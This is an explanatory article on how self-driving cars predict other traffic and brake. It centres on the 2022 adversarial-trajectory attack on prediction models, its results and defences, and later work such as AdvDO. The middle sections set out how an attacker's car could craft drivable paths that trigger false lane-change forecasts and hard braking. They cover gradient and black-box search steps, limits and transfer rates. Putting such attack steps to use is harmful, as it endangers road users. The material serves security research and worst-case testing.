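# Prediction errors and hard braking in self-driving cars: adversarial trajectories, road crashes and worst-case testing

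## How a self-driving car predicts other traffic and when it brakes

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses an automated driving system (ADS) of hardware and software to drive without human control. One of the system's tasks is trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. The car needs this forecast because it cannot stop or swerve instantly, so it must set its speed according to where it expects others to be when it reaches them. If the forecast is wrong, the car may brake hard for a danger that does not exist or brake too late for a real one.

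A self-driving car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a city road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h, or 34 mph). Another car is slightly ahead of it in the left-hand lane. The driver of that car drifts a few tens of centimetres to the right but stays inside the lane markings and does not intend to leave them. The ADS forecasts a lane change from the drift. The forecast path crosses the stretch of road that the self-driving car is about to enter, so the ADS brakes unnecessarily. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe deliberately causing a scene like this in a simulator running real driving software.

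### From sensors to brakes

The drift leads to braking through four steps: perception, prediction, planning and control. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes these steps at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Perception uses data from cameras, radar, infrared cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and track the speed and direction of each. Prediction forecasts where each of them will go. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the car's own path and speed. Control turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Waymo describes the same order for its robotaxis. Zhang and colleagues count prediction as part of perception, but the sequence is the same.

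The predictor's main input is recent motion. Most models take two to three seconds of past positions, sampled two to ten times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. The predictor they examined in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, takes two seconds at ten samples a second. Many predictors also use the vehicle's heading, a map, and the movements of nearby traffic. Zoox's predictor uses an overhead picture of the scene with about 60 layers of information. One layer can mark which pedestrians are holding a phone, because people with phones tend to behave differently.

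The survey *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the predictor as a model that learns how probable each future path is, given the observed past and the surroundings, and typically outputs K candidate paths. Zoox's predictor gives each path a probability, predicts up to about eight seconds ahead, and recalculates everything every tenth of a second.

The predictor needs several candidates because the same past movement can lead to different futures. A lane change takes a few seconds and begins with a small sideways drift. Twenty points that show such a drift could come from a driver who is starting to change lane or from one who is adjusting the radio. The predictor can only divide the probability between the two outcomes, say 70% for the lane change and 30% for carrying straight on, based on what usually followed similar drifts in its training data. Kai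 Wang, who directs prediction at Zoox, says the team has plenty of such data, since every recording shows where things actually went. Wang says the main challenge is that "the future is inherently uncertain".

The planner has to turn these probabilities into a single motion. It might act on the most probable path alone, or brake for any dangerous path whose probability exceeds some threshold. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes two more elaborate arrangements in current systems. The planner can plan for several futures at once, or a separate safety filter can trigger a stop when another road user departs from the forecast. With such a filter, a wrong forecast can lead to hard braking even if it contained no danger, because a harmless but unforeseen move by another car can trigger the stop. Some hard stops involve no forecast from the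 main predictor. Waymo, for instance, fits its cars with independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car when the primary system fails to respond.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score predictors mainly by distance. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual positions over the forecast period. For a forecast with T time steps, in which p̂ₜ is the predicted and pₜ the actual position at step t,

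ADE = (1/T) × (‖p̂₁ − p₁‖ + … + ‖p̂_T − p_T‖).

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone, ‖p̂_T − p_T‖.

In the lane-drift scene, suppose the predictor forecasts the other car's position one, two and three seconds ahead. The car drives straight on, but the forecast places it 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6 metres too far to the right at those times. The average displacement error (ADE) is (0.6 + 1.8 + 3.6)/3 = 2.0 metres. The final displacement error (FDE) is 3.6 metres, about the width of an urban lane, so the forecast ends with the car in the wrong lane.

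Suppose the forecast had instead kept the other car in its lane and placed it 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6 metres too far ahead. The ADE and FDE would be the same, but the self-driving car would have no reason to brake. Both measure only the size of an error, not its direction, so Zhang and colleagues added four directional measures (left, right, front and rear).

When a predictor outputs several candidate paths, researchers often report the minimum ADE (minADE), which is the ADE of the candidate closest to the path the vehicle actually took. A predictor that gave 70% probability to the lane change and 30% to a perfectly accurate straight path would have a minADE of zero, but a planner that acts on the most probable path would still brake.

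### How hard the car has to brake

A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v has an average speed of v/2 and takes v/a seconds to stop, so it covers v²/(2a). *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure how dangerous a traffic situation is, gives this as the minimum stopping distance. Turned round, it yields the deceleration that a car needs in order to stop within a distance d:

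a = v²/(2d).

If the other car's forecast path crosses the self-driving car's path at distance d ahead, and the planner decides to stop before the crossing, the car must decelerate at v²/(2d) or more, where v is its speed. At 15 m/s, with the crossing point 18.75 metres ahead, that is 225/37.5 = 6 m/s². This is hard braking, meaning deceleration well above that of normal driving, although companies, researchers and agencies set different thresholds. If the crossing point is 9.4 metres ahead, the car needs to decelerate at 12 m/s², but tyres on dry road can manage only roughly 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². The car would brake as hard as it could and stop about two metres beyond the crossing point.

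The deceleration needed to stop doubles when the distance halves and quadruples when the speed doubles. A small sideways shift in another vehicle's predicted path can therefore greatly increase the braking required. When two paths meet at a shallow angle, moving one by half a metre may bring the crossing point many metres closer.

How hard a self-driving car brakes depends as much on its planner's rules as on the forecast, so the same wrong forecast could produce a gentle slowdown in one car and an emergency stop in another. For a car following another in the same lane, the review gives a version of the formula based on the difference between their speeds. If the drifting car did merge at 15 m/s in front of a self-driving car also doing 15 m/s, that difference would be zero, and the self-driving car would only need to ease off and let the gap grow. Braking at 6 or 12 m/s² becomes necessary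 because the planner treats the crossing point as a fixed barrier and tries to stop behind it, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the yielding logic in Apollo's planning code.

The effect of a false forecast also depends on how long it lasts. If the brakes respond at once and the planner commands a deceleration of 6 m/s², a false forecast that lasts 0.3 seconds slows the car by 1.8 m/s, which passengers would feel as a jolt. One that lasts a second slows the car from 54 km/h to about 32 km/h.

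### Why hard braking endangers the traffic behind

Two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 30 metres, then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs another 33 metres to stop. The rear car therefore needs about 63 metres but has only 55 (the 30-metre gap plus the front car's 25), so it hits the stationary front car at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

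If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it takes almost 67 metres to stop. The follower still needs 63 metres to stop but now has nearly 97, so there is no collision. In this example the 30-metre gap happens to equal the distance the follower covers while reacting, so the follower stops in time as long as the leader brakes no harder than the follower can.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns this reasoning into a general formula for a safe following distance. Leaving out a term for a follower that is still accelerating when the leader brakes, it reads

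d = v_r ρ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, b_r is the braking it can count on, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. With the numbers above, the safe distance is 30 + 33.3 − 25 = 38.3 metres, about 8 metres more than the follower had.

The formula's weak point is b_f, because the driver behind has to guess it. If the front car brakes harder than the driver assumed, the guarantee fails and a crash may follow. Assuming unlimited braking would remove the risk, but drivers would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. In the example that means a gap of 63 metres, and according to the paper, normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. Drivers therefore leave gaps that suit ordinary braking. A self-driving car that brakes hard on an open road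 is braking harder than they allowed for, and they may react more slowly than usual because they can see no reason for it ahead.

Hard braking can also cause a crash further back in a line of cars, even if the first follower stops in time. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how each driver reacts with some delay to the one in front, so that the delays add up.

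### Needless braking and late braking

Needless braking is hard braking for a conflict that would not have happened, as in the lane-drift scene. It mainly harms the traffic behind. Late braking happens when the self-driving car doesn't predict a real conflict until little room remains. If another car is about to cross 37.5 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 15 m/s, every second without a correct forecast uses up 15 of those metres.

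| Time before the forecast is right | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 37.5 m | 3 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 22.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 7.5 m | 15 m/s² (beyond what tyres allow) |

Late braking is therefore often also hard braking. If a log shows only a sharp deceleration, an investigator cannot tell which failure occurred without finding out what the other road user did next.

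In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) measured both failures in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used recordings of real human movement to animate simulated pedestrians, then tested driving models from published research among them. The false positive braking rate, the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crossed, was 33% for a model called InterFuser. It rose to 64% when the pedestrians stood about and never crossed, and in one run the car waited 12 seconds for a person who was standing still. When every pedestrian crossed from left to right, InterFuser kept forecasting movement from right to left, which Ramesh and colleagues attributed to an imbalance in its training data. It braked late and hit pedestrians 8.35 times per kilometre, compared with 0.16 in the runs with idle pedestrians.

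The benchmark crowds its routes with people who step into the road, so its crash rates are weak evidence about real streets, and its braking figure includes both gentle and hard braking. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because it shows that the same model was too cautious with people who stood still and not cautious enough with people who crossed from the less familiar side. Making the model more cautious with everyone would have reduced the late braking but increased the needless braking.

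Whether braking was needless is also judged in hindsight. Suppose 100 encounters look identical to the ADS, and the pedestrian steps out in ten of them. A planner that always brakes does so needlessly in 90, while one that never brakes before the pedestrian steps out is too late in ten. Braking may well be the right choice in all 100 if the speed is low and nobody is following closely. To reduce both kinds of error, the predictor has to get better at distinguishing the ten encounters from the other 90.

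### Prediction errors and perception errors

A car can also brake needlessly because of a perception error, in which the ADS is wrong about what is currently around it. For example, the software may classify a plastic bag as something solid and so report an obstacle that is not there. In a prediction error, the ADS correctly detects another car and measures its position and speed, but incorrectly forecasts what it will do in the next few seconds.

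Late braking has the same two sources. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the car in front vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in highway-following tests, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Better prediction of the car's behaviour would not have helped while it was missing from the data.

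Sensing errors and prediction errors need different remedies. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that engineers can check sensing against large sets of recordings in which the true positions are known, and can add independent sensors so that at least two subsystems detect each object. A second sensor doesn't correct a pure prediction error, because a camera and a lidar may agree to the centimetre on where the other car is, but neither can measure what its driver will do next.

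A perception error can lead to a prediction error. A drift of 20 centimetres in a vehicle's recorded path may be real movement or tracking noise, and the predictor receives the same numbers either way. If the drift is noise and the predictor forecasts a lane change from it, a small tracking error has produced a larger error in the forecast.

### Adversarial examples and the worst case

Most drifts within a lane lead to no false alarm. Researchers have borrowed a method from machine learning security to find the ones that do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles an original one but shifts the model's output to whatever the attacker wants. Much of the early work used altered images. A trajectory predictor takes in movement, so an attacker would have to produce the altered input by driving on the road. An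 adversarial trajectory is therefore a drivable path, close to a normal one, chosen to make the predictor err as much as possible.

How the attacker searches for that path depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which way to shift each past position so that the error grows fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker then usually tries many variations and keeps improving the best ones. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and says that white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

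The method is useful even if nobody would attack a car in this way. Researchers normally report ADE and FDE as averages over a dataset, and averages hide rare failures. If a predictor is off by 1 metre in 999 forecasts and by 8 metres in one, its mean error is 1.007 metres, but its worst-case error, the largest error over a stated set of realistic inputs, is 8 metres. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial search can find such cases, since an ordinary driver could produce the same path by accident.

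Any worst-case figure depends on which inputs the researchers allow, and a looser definition of "realistic" will give a larger error. The search may also miss the worst input. If it finds an error of 8 metres, the worst case is at least 8 metres but may be 10.

A large prediction error also does not necessarily lead to bad driving, so the type of test matters. In an open-loop test, the software runs on recorded traffic that does not respond to it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its predictions and the surrounding traffic responds. For the rear-end collision worked out above, a replay could not show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, because that car would continue along its recorded path when the self-driving car braked.

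### Systems that learn prediction and planning together

The four-step chain simplifies how some newer systems work. When engineers build prediction and planning separately, the planner may not be able to use the predictor's forecasts well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, presents end-to-end driving as a response to this problem, with developers training the whole system around the final driving behaviour. Many systems called end-to-end still have distinct internal parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned component that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own candidate paths, and a separate layer that checks those paths before the car follows them. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end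 systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Merging the steps makes prediction errors harder to see but does not remove them. Researchers have attacked end-to-end models too, and there is evidence that learned driving models make such errors even without an attack. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from the internal signals of several driving models where a neighbouring car would be one to four seconds later. The signals did contain this information, but in near-collisions they often reflected the critical vehicle too late, even though the models scored well overall in closed-loop simulation. When the team replaced a wrong internal forecast with the correct one, the car's planned path, read from the signals in the same way, shifted towards a safer one.

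## The 2022 experiment that made a simulated car brake hard

By 2022, researchers had shown they could mislead a self-driving car's object detection, object tracking and lane detection by tampering with sensor signals or adding physical patches to the scene. Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Irvine, attacked the prediction step instead. Their attacker drives another car in a way meant to cause prediction errors, without tampering with the victim's sensors. They presented the work in June 2022 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

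Zhang and colleagues call their method the first adversarial attack on trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles to consider real-world constraints and impacts. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) had already altered the paths of other road users, and redrawn the lidar data to match, but it aimed to make complete driving systems fail, so a failure could begin in perception, prediction or planning. Zhang and colleagues isolated the predictor, measured how wrong its forecasts became, and worked out how hard the car would then have to brake.

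### One car on a crafted path

The attacker controls a single car near the self-driving car. The team built white-box and black-box versions of the attack. In both, the attacker picks a period in the near future, forecasts how the surrounding traffic will move during it, and computes a path for that period. The attacker's car must then follow the path exactly, and software could do the driving.

Errors in the attacker's own forecast of the traffic weakened the attack only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on 75 city scenes, attacks computed from forecast traffic produced 95% of the error of attacks computed from the traffic's true movements. In a separate test, they deleted half or all of the other road users, which seemed not to affect the error under attack. That error depended almost entirely on how the attacker's car had moved.

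The attacker chooses one of six quantities to maximise: the ADE, the FDE, or the forecast's average deviation to the left, right, front or rear. A fake lane change to the left requires a forecast that errs to the left, and a fake slowdown requires one that errs to the rear. The directional measure is

D = (1/T) × [(p̂₁ − p₁)·r₁ + … + (p̂_T − p_T)·r_T],

where p̂ₜ and pₜ are the predicted and actual positions at step t, and rₜ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the chosen direction relative to the car's real motion. Errors in the opposite direction count as negative. The lane-drift forecast described earlier, with errors of 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6 metres to the right, scores 2.0 metres to the right and −2.0 metres to the left.

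Without limits, the largest errors would come from absurd inputs, such as a car that jumps sideways. The attack therefore alters a recorded path within two sets of limits. No position may move by more than 1 metre. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre of room on each side, so it stays in its lane. Speed, lengthwise and sideways acceleration, and the rate of change of each acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their average in the dataset. This check includes three unaltered positions before and after the altered stretch, so that the car joins its real path smoothly.

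### Two ways to search

The white-box search uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for maximising or minimising a quantity under constraints. It runs as follows:

1. Shift each past position of the attacker's car by a small random amount.
2. Check the limits. If the shifts break any of them, multiply every shift by the same factor θ, the largest number between 0 and 1 that brings the whole path back within the limits.
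3. Feed the altered path to the predictor and measure the chosen error.
4. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each position so that the error grows fastest, and adjust the shifts accordingly.
5. Repeat up to 100 times and keep the path that caused the largest error.

For example, if one position is 1.6 metres from the recorded path, θ is at most 0.625, and all the other shifts shrink by the same proportion.

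The black-box search can't calculate a gradient, so it uses particle swarm optimisation. It starts with ten different candidate sets of shifts, called "particles". In each round, the predictor scores all ten. Each particle then moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best set it has found, and partly towards the best set any of the ten has found. The search runs for 100 rounds, or about 1,000 trials.

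That is enough because an attacker has few numbers to choose. In one of the datasets, the predictor receives six past positions, each with two coordinates, so an attack on one forecast involves only 12 numbers. On that dataset, the black-box search did about as well as the white-box one, although it needed larger shifts. Keeping the predictor's parameters secret would therefore do very little to protect a car from an attacker who could query the predictor freely.

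The basic attack corrupts a single forecast. A longer version corrupts every forecast for up to three seconds. At two forecasts a second, a three-second attack has to raise the average error of six successive forecasts with one continuous path. Each position on that path feeds into several forecasts, so a shift that makes one forecast worse may make the next one better.

### How wrong the forecasts became

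Zhang and colleagues tested three published predictors. FQA uses only past positions, GRIP++ adds the direction each vehicle points, and Trajectron++ adds physical quantities such as speed and, in one version, a map. Trajectron++ outputs several paths with probabilities, and the team scored only the most probable one. They picked 100 scenarios at random from each of three datasets, Apolloscape and nuScenes for city traffic and NGSIM for highway traffic. The forecasts covered three seconds in Apolloscape, five in NGSIM and six in nuScenes.

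The table gives the ADE in metres on the recorded paths and then under the white-box attack on a single forecast.

| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | not tested | not tested | 2.69 → 6.81 |

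The attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. These percentages depend heavily on how accurate the forecasts were before the attack. The rise in ADE ranged from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM, where the normal forecast was already more than 7 metres off, to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. The average error across the ten combinations of model and dataset roughly doubled, from 3.9 to 7.8 metres.

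In 62.2% of the attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, or half the width of a lane. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the point beyond which a wrong forecast will probably change how the car drives, because the last predicted position is then likely to be in another lane. They appear to apply this threshold to both lengthwise deviations, which averaged 3.84 metres, and sideways deviations, which averaged 2.03 metres. The 62.2% is therefore not the share of attacks that placed the other car in the wrong lane.

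Tighter conditions weakened the attack but did not stop it. On Apolloscape, the single-forecast attack with the 1-metre limit raised ADE by 239%, and 53.6% of deviations exceeded half a lane. When no position could move by more than 20 centimetres, ADE still rose by 86%, and 27% of deviations exceeded half a lane. A 20-centimetre shift is hard to see from a neighbouring car and well within the range that ordinary drivers wander. The three-second attack raised ADE by 142%, and 22% of deviations exceeded half a lane. The three-second figures are more relevant to braking, because a car that renews its forecast many times a second may recover from a single bad one before it has slowed much.

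An attacker might also prepare a path on one predictor and use it against another. In 90.25% of such transfers, the second predictor's error was higher than without an attack. Paths prepared on Trajectron++ caused 64.7% as much error on FQA as on Trajectron++, while those prepared on FQA caused only 16.5% as much error on Trajectron++ as on FQA. The team suggests this is because Trajectron++ uses more features of the movement, which a path optimised on fewer features can't fully exploit.

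Trajectron++ was the most accurate predictor on recorded Apolloscape and NGSIM traffic, but under direct attack FQA had the smaller error on both. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so altering earlier ones has little effect, whereas Trajectron++ uses the whole recorded movement, so an attacker can exploit every position. A developer choosing between the two by ordinary ADE would therefore have picked the one that did worse under attack.

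Zhang and colleagues recommend map input because an attacker can't alter a map by driving. Their results support this only in part. The map reduced Trajectron++'s ADE under attack by 22%, from 8.73 to 6.81 metres. But it reduced the ADE of normal forecasts even more, from 5.31 to 2.69 metres, so the attack added 4.1 metres of error with the map and 3.4 without it. Deviation to the left, the relevant measure for a fake lane change to the left, was 2.1 metres with or without the map. The map made the forecasts better overall, but these numbers don't clearly show that it made the predictor less sensitive to the attack.

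### From a wrong forecast to the brakes

To test how such errors would affect driving, the team ran three-second attacks on the GRIP++ predictor in three scenes from Apolloscape.

In the first case, the attacker's car travels beside the self-driving car and stays in its lane. Without an attack, the forecast is off by 0.18 metres sideways. The attacker may shift each position by up to half a metre and aims for the largest deviation to the left, where the self-driving car is. This raises the average deviation to 1.27 metres. In the first three time steps, the forecast path crosses the self-driving car's upcoming path, as it would if the attacker were changing lanes. Under Apollo's yielding logic, the self-driving car would have to decelerate at 12 m/s² to stop before the crossing point.

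In the second scene, the attacker's car really does move into the self-driving car's lane, a manoeuvre the predictor normally recognises early. The attacker, now with a limit of 1 metre, searches for a path that pushes the forecast to the right. The average deviation to the right doubles from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, and the forecasts show a car going straight on. The self-driving car detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. At 15 m/s it would cover 37.5 metres in that time, the entire distance available in the earlier table on late braking. This may well be the most dangerous of the three cases, because the two cars' paths actually conflict.

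In the third scene, the attacker's car is about 10 metres ahead in the same lane and moving at an almost constant speed. Small changes in its speed increase the forecast's average rearward error from 0.22 to 2.99 metres. At one point the predicted path is only half as long as before, so the planner slows the self-driving car even though the car ahead isn't slowing. Zhang and colleagues say this could cause a mild loss of speed, hard braking or a collision, depending on the gap.

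The team then tried the fake lane change on Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo's own predictor, which differs from the three in the main experiment, forecast a lane change, and the simulated car braked. The team's project page, *Prediction-ADV*, describes this as a hard brake, but neither the page nor the paper gives the deceleration. This single demonstration shows that a crafted path can cause complete driving software to brake, but it doesn't give a success rate.

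### What the 12 m/s² means

The planning logic requires a deceleration of 12 m/s², but no simulated or real car slowed at that rate. Tyres cannot deliver that much, and the software sets an even lower limit. According to *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a study of four open driving systems, Apollo limits its deceleration to 6 m/s² and lets it build up by no more than 4 m/s² each second, so reaching the full 6 m/s² takes at least 1.5 seconds. The false crossing lasted for three forecasts at half-second intervals, which is between 1 and 1.5 seconds. With those limits, the braking would peak at between 4 and 6 m/s².

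That still counts as hard braking by Apollo's standard. *scenoRITA* (2021), a method for generating test scenarios, uses a threshold of 4 m/s² set by Apollo's developers. The risk of a rear-end collision is less clear. At 6 m/s² or less, the driver following 30 metres behind in the earlier example would have had just enough room to stop, though a driver following more closely might not. Zhang and colleagues infer this risk from the demanded deceleration and report no test with a car behind.

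The limit is also a drawback when the danger is real. In the earlier example at 15 m/s, where the demand was 12 m/s², the crossing point was 9.4 metres ahead, but by the 2024 study's calculation Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop from that speed. If the other car had really been changing lane and the planner had been right to stop, Apollo would have stopped far too late.

In the first scene, an average deviation of 1.27 metres set off the brakes, even though this is well below the paper's 1.85-metre threshold for a likely effect on driving. This is partly because forecasts get worse towards the end. If the error grows steadily over six steps and averages 1.27 metres, it reaches about 2.2 metres at the last step. A car with 1 metre to spare on each side would then be predicted to end up more than a metre over the line. The 1.27 metres is also an average over six successive forecasts, and one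 of them may have been worse.

The half-lane threshold is a poor guide to which attacks would make the car brake. A deviation below it can trigger braking when the two cars are side by side, while a larger one may have no effect if the other car is far away or the error points away from the self-driving car's path. In the three-second attacks, 22% of deviations exceeded the threshold, but the share that would have caused a car to brake could be higher or lower. Finding that share would require running the planner on every scenario.

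### Could a real car drive these paths?

Nobody drove the paths on a road. To reproduce the smallest shifts, an attacker would have to follow the computed path to within a few centimetres, and the victim car's perception system would add measurement noise before the data reached the predictor. The paper's argument that the paths are realistic is based on its limits for speed and acceleration.

Those limits vary between datasets because the team derived them from the spread of values in each one. The largest permitted lengthwise acceleration is 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM, 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes and 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, the source of all three driving scenes. The Apolloscape limit is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. It may be so high partly because of noisy position measurements, since small errors in position turn into large errors in acceleration. Either way, an ordinary driver wouldn't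 necessarily take a path that satisfies the Apolloscape limits.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for doubt in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*. They re-created the attack and ran it against Trajectron++ on left turns that people had driven in a simulator. The altered paths had average accelerations above 30 m/s², three times what tyres allow, and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres. The re-created attack raised the ADE from 0.12 metres to 3.07. When the team altered the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, the paths became drivable, but the ADE rose only to 1.03 metres. It rose only to 0.25 metres when the car also had to stay close to its original path afterwards.

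This result doesn't carry over directly to Apolloscape. Schumann and colleagues point out that their recordings include collisions, with extreme movements that loosened the limits. Their data also had ten positions a second, while Apolloscape has two. Software estimates acceleration from three successive positions, and moving the middle one by 20 centimetres changes the estimate by 0.4/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. That is 1.6 m/s² at half-second intervals and 40 m/s² at tenth-second intervals, so a wobble that is impossible in their data can look unremarkable in Apolloscape.

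The highway result, where the limits were tight, is probably the strongest evidence for the original claim. On NGSIM, with lengthwise acceleration held to 1.5 m/s² and sideways acceleration to 0.6 m/s², the attack still raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 2.3 to 9.6 metres and its average deviation to the left to 4.4 metres, more than a lane. The other two models' predictions deviated much less, by an average of about 1.1 to 1.2 metres to the left.

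All three predictors date from 2019 and 2020, and the experiment doesn't show how the predictors in today's robotaxis would respond. Work on attacks has continued with *AdvDO*, which builds its paths from a model of how vehicles move, and the black-box *DTP-Attack* (2026).

### Defences and what they cost

In the crafted paths, the car's acceleration changed often, which is rare in normal driving. Zhang and colleagues based their defences on this. In one, data augmentation, they added random shifts, within the same limits, to half of the training paths so that the predictor would learn to cope with them. Another, smoothing, replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If a car's positions alternate between 30 centimetres left and 30 centimetres right of its course, smoothing reduces the swing to 10 centimetres each way, but it doesn't change a steady drift.

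They ran a demanding test of the defences on Apolloscape, using an attacker who planned around them. The percentages below are averages over the error measures.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, both in training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only the paths a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

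Even the best of these leaves most of the error that the attack adds. If the 26% reduction applied to GRIP++'s ADE on Apolloscape, the error under attack would fall from 7.1 to 5.3 metres, while the normal error would rise from 2.0 to 2.2. The normal error matters more often, because a car makes nearly all its forecasts in traffic where nobody is attacking it.

The defences worked better in some driving scenes than in others. In the fake lane change, augmentation reduced the deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the required deceleration from 12 to 6 m/s². The deviation fell by less than a third, but the deceleration halved because the forecast path now crossed the self-driving car's path twice as far ahead. Even so, 6 m/s² is the hardest that Apollo brakes. Smoothing worked against the fake slowdown, which relied on an unsteady speed. Neither method helped with the hidden lane change, because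 that path was smooth for most of its length.

The detector in the third row of the table measures how much a car's acceleration varies and flags the path if the variation exceeds a set threshold. It did better than a trained classifier, catching 88% of the crafted paths, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one path in 10,000 were an attack, a million paths would include 100 attacks. The detector would catch 88 of them and also flag about 270,000 normal paths, so only about one flag in 3,000 would be correct. In traffic with 20 other cars nearby, it would typically be flagging five of them.

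A self-driving car that braked or pulled over in response to such a flag would cause the needless braking that the defence is supposed to prevent. The detector can support little more than a mild response such as smoothing, which itself reduces accuracy. The detector's weakness also follows from the attack's design, because the closer a crafted path stays to ordinary driving, the harder it is to distinguish from an ordinary driver's path.

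Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training, which trains a predictor on attacks as they are generated, because it takes a lot of computation and may not generalise to attacks with other aims. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) did use it in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) still describes systematic approaches to defence as largely unexplored.

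### The case for testing the worst case

Zhang and colleagues mainly recommend that developers measure how a predictor performs in hard or adversarial scenes as well as on average. They say paths like the crafted ones can also occur in ordinary traffic with reasonable probability, but they don't estimate how often. The detector's false alarms only weakly support this claim, because a normal path with the same uneven acceleration doesn't necessarily mislead the predictor.

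Some large prediction errors occurred without any adversarial search. In one recorded scene, a car brakes for a stop sign, but all three predictors forecast that it will continue at a steady speed. In another, a car turns right at a junction after giving little sign of it beforehand, and the forecasts are again badly wrong. On Apolloscape, the normal ADE was 31% higher in scenes where the car's average acceleration exceeded 1 m/s². The team suggests building knowledge of traffic rules into the predictor, since a driver's recent motion may give no hint of a stop that the sign makes almost certain.

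The experiment only partly meets the standard it proposes. The search looks for the worst path in each scenario, but the published errors are averages over 100 scenarios, which hide the largest errors. The errors are also measured in metres, and the fake lane change showed that an error's size in metres is only loosely related to braking. Later work, starting with *AdvDO*, therefore added planning-aware measures, which weigh a prediction error by its effect on the car's own plan.

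## Later attacks on trajectory prediction, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 experiment left it unclear whether a real car could drive the crafted paths and whether a false forecast would lead to a crash. *AdvDO*, which Yulong Cao and colleagues at Nvidia and three universities published later that year, addressed both questions.

### Keeping the crafted path drivable

The 2022 search derived its limits for nuScenes from positions recorded only twice a second, which give unreliable accelerations. The highest acceleration in that data is more than 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach.

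Cao's team altered the driver's actions instead of the positions. At each step the attacker chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which describes how tightly the car turns. A simple model of a vehicle converts these into motion:

v_next = v + a × Δt

θ_next = θ + v × κ × Δt

At each step, the car moves a distance v × Δt in the direction θ, where v is the speed, θ the heading and Δt the time between steps. The car can't jump sideways in this model because it must turn before it can travel in a new direction. As long as a and κ stay within the limits of a real car, the whole path should be drivable.

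The model is also differentiable. This means that software can calculate how a slightly harder acceleration at the first step would move every later position, and how much those movements would add to the prediction error. The attack works as follows:

1. Fill in extra points between the recorded positions, and find accelerations and curvatures that take the car through the recorded ones without breaking physical limits.
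2. Score the path. The score rises with the prediction error and falls if the car comes close to other vehicles, strays more than about 1 metre from its original path or exceeds the limits.
3. Calculate how each acceleration and curvature affects the score, adjust them all, and repeat 30 times.
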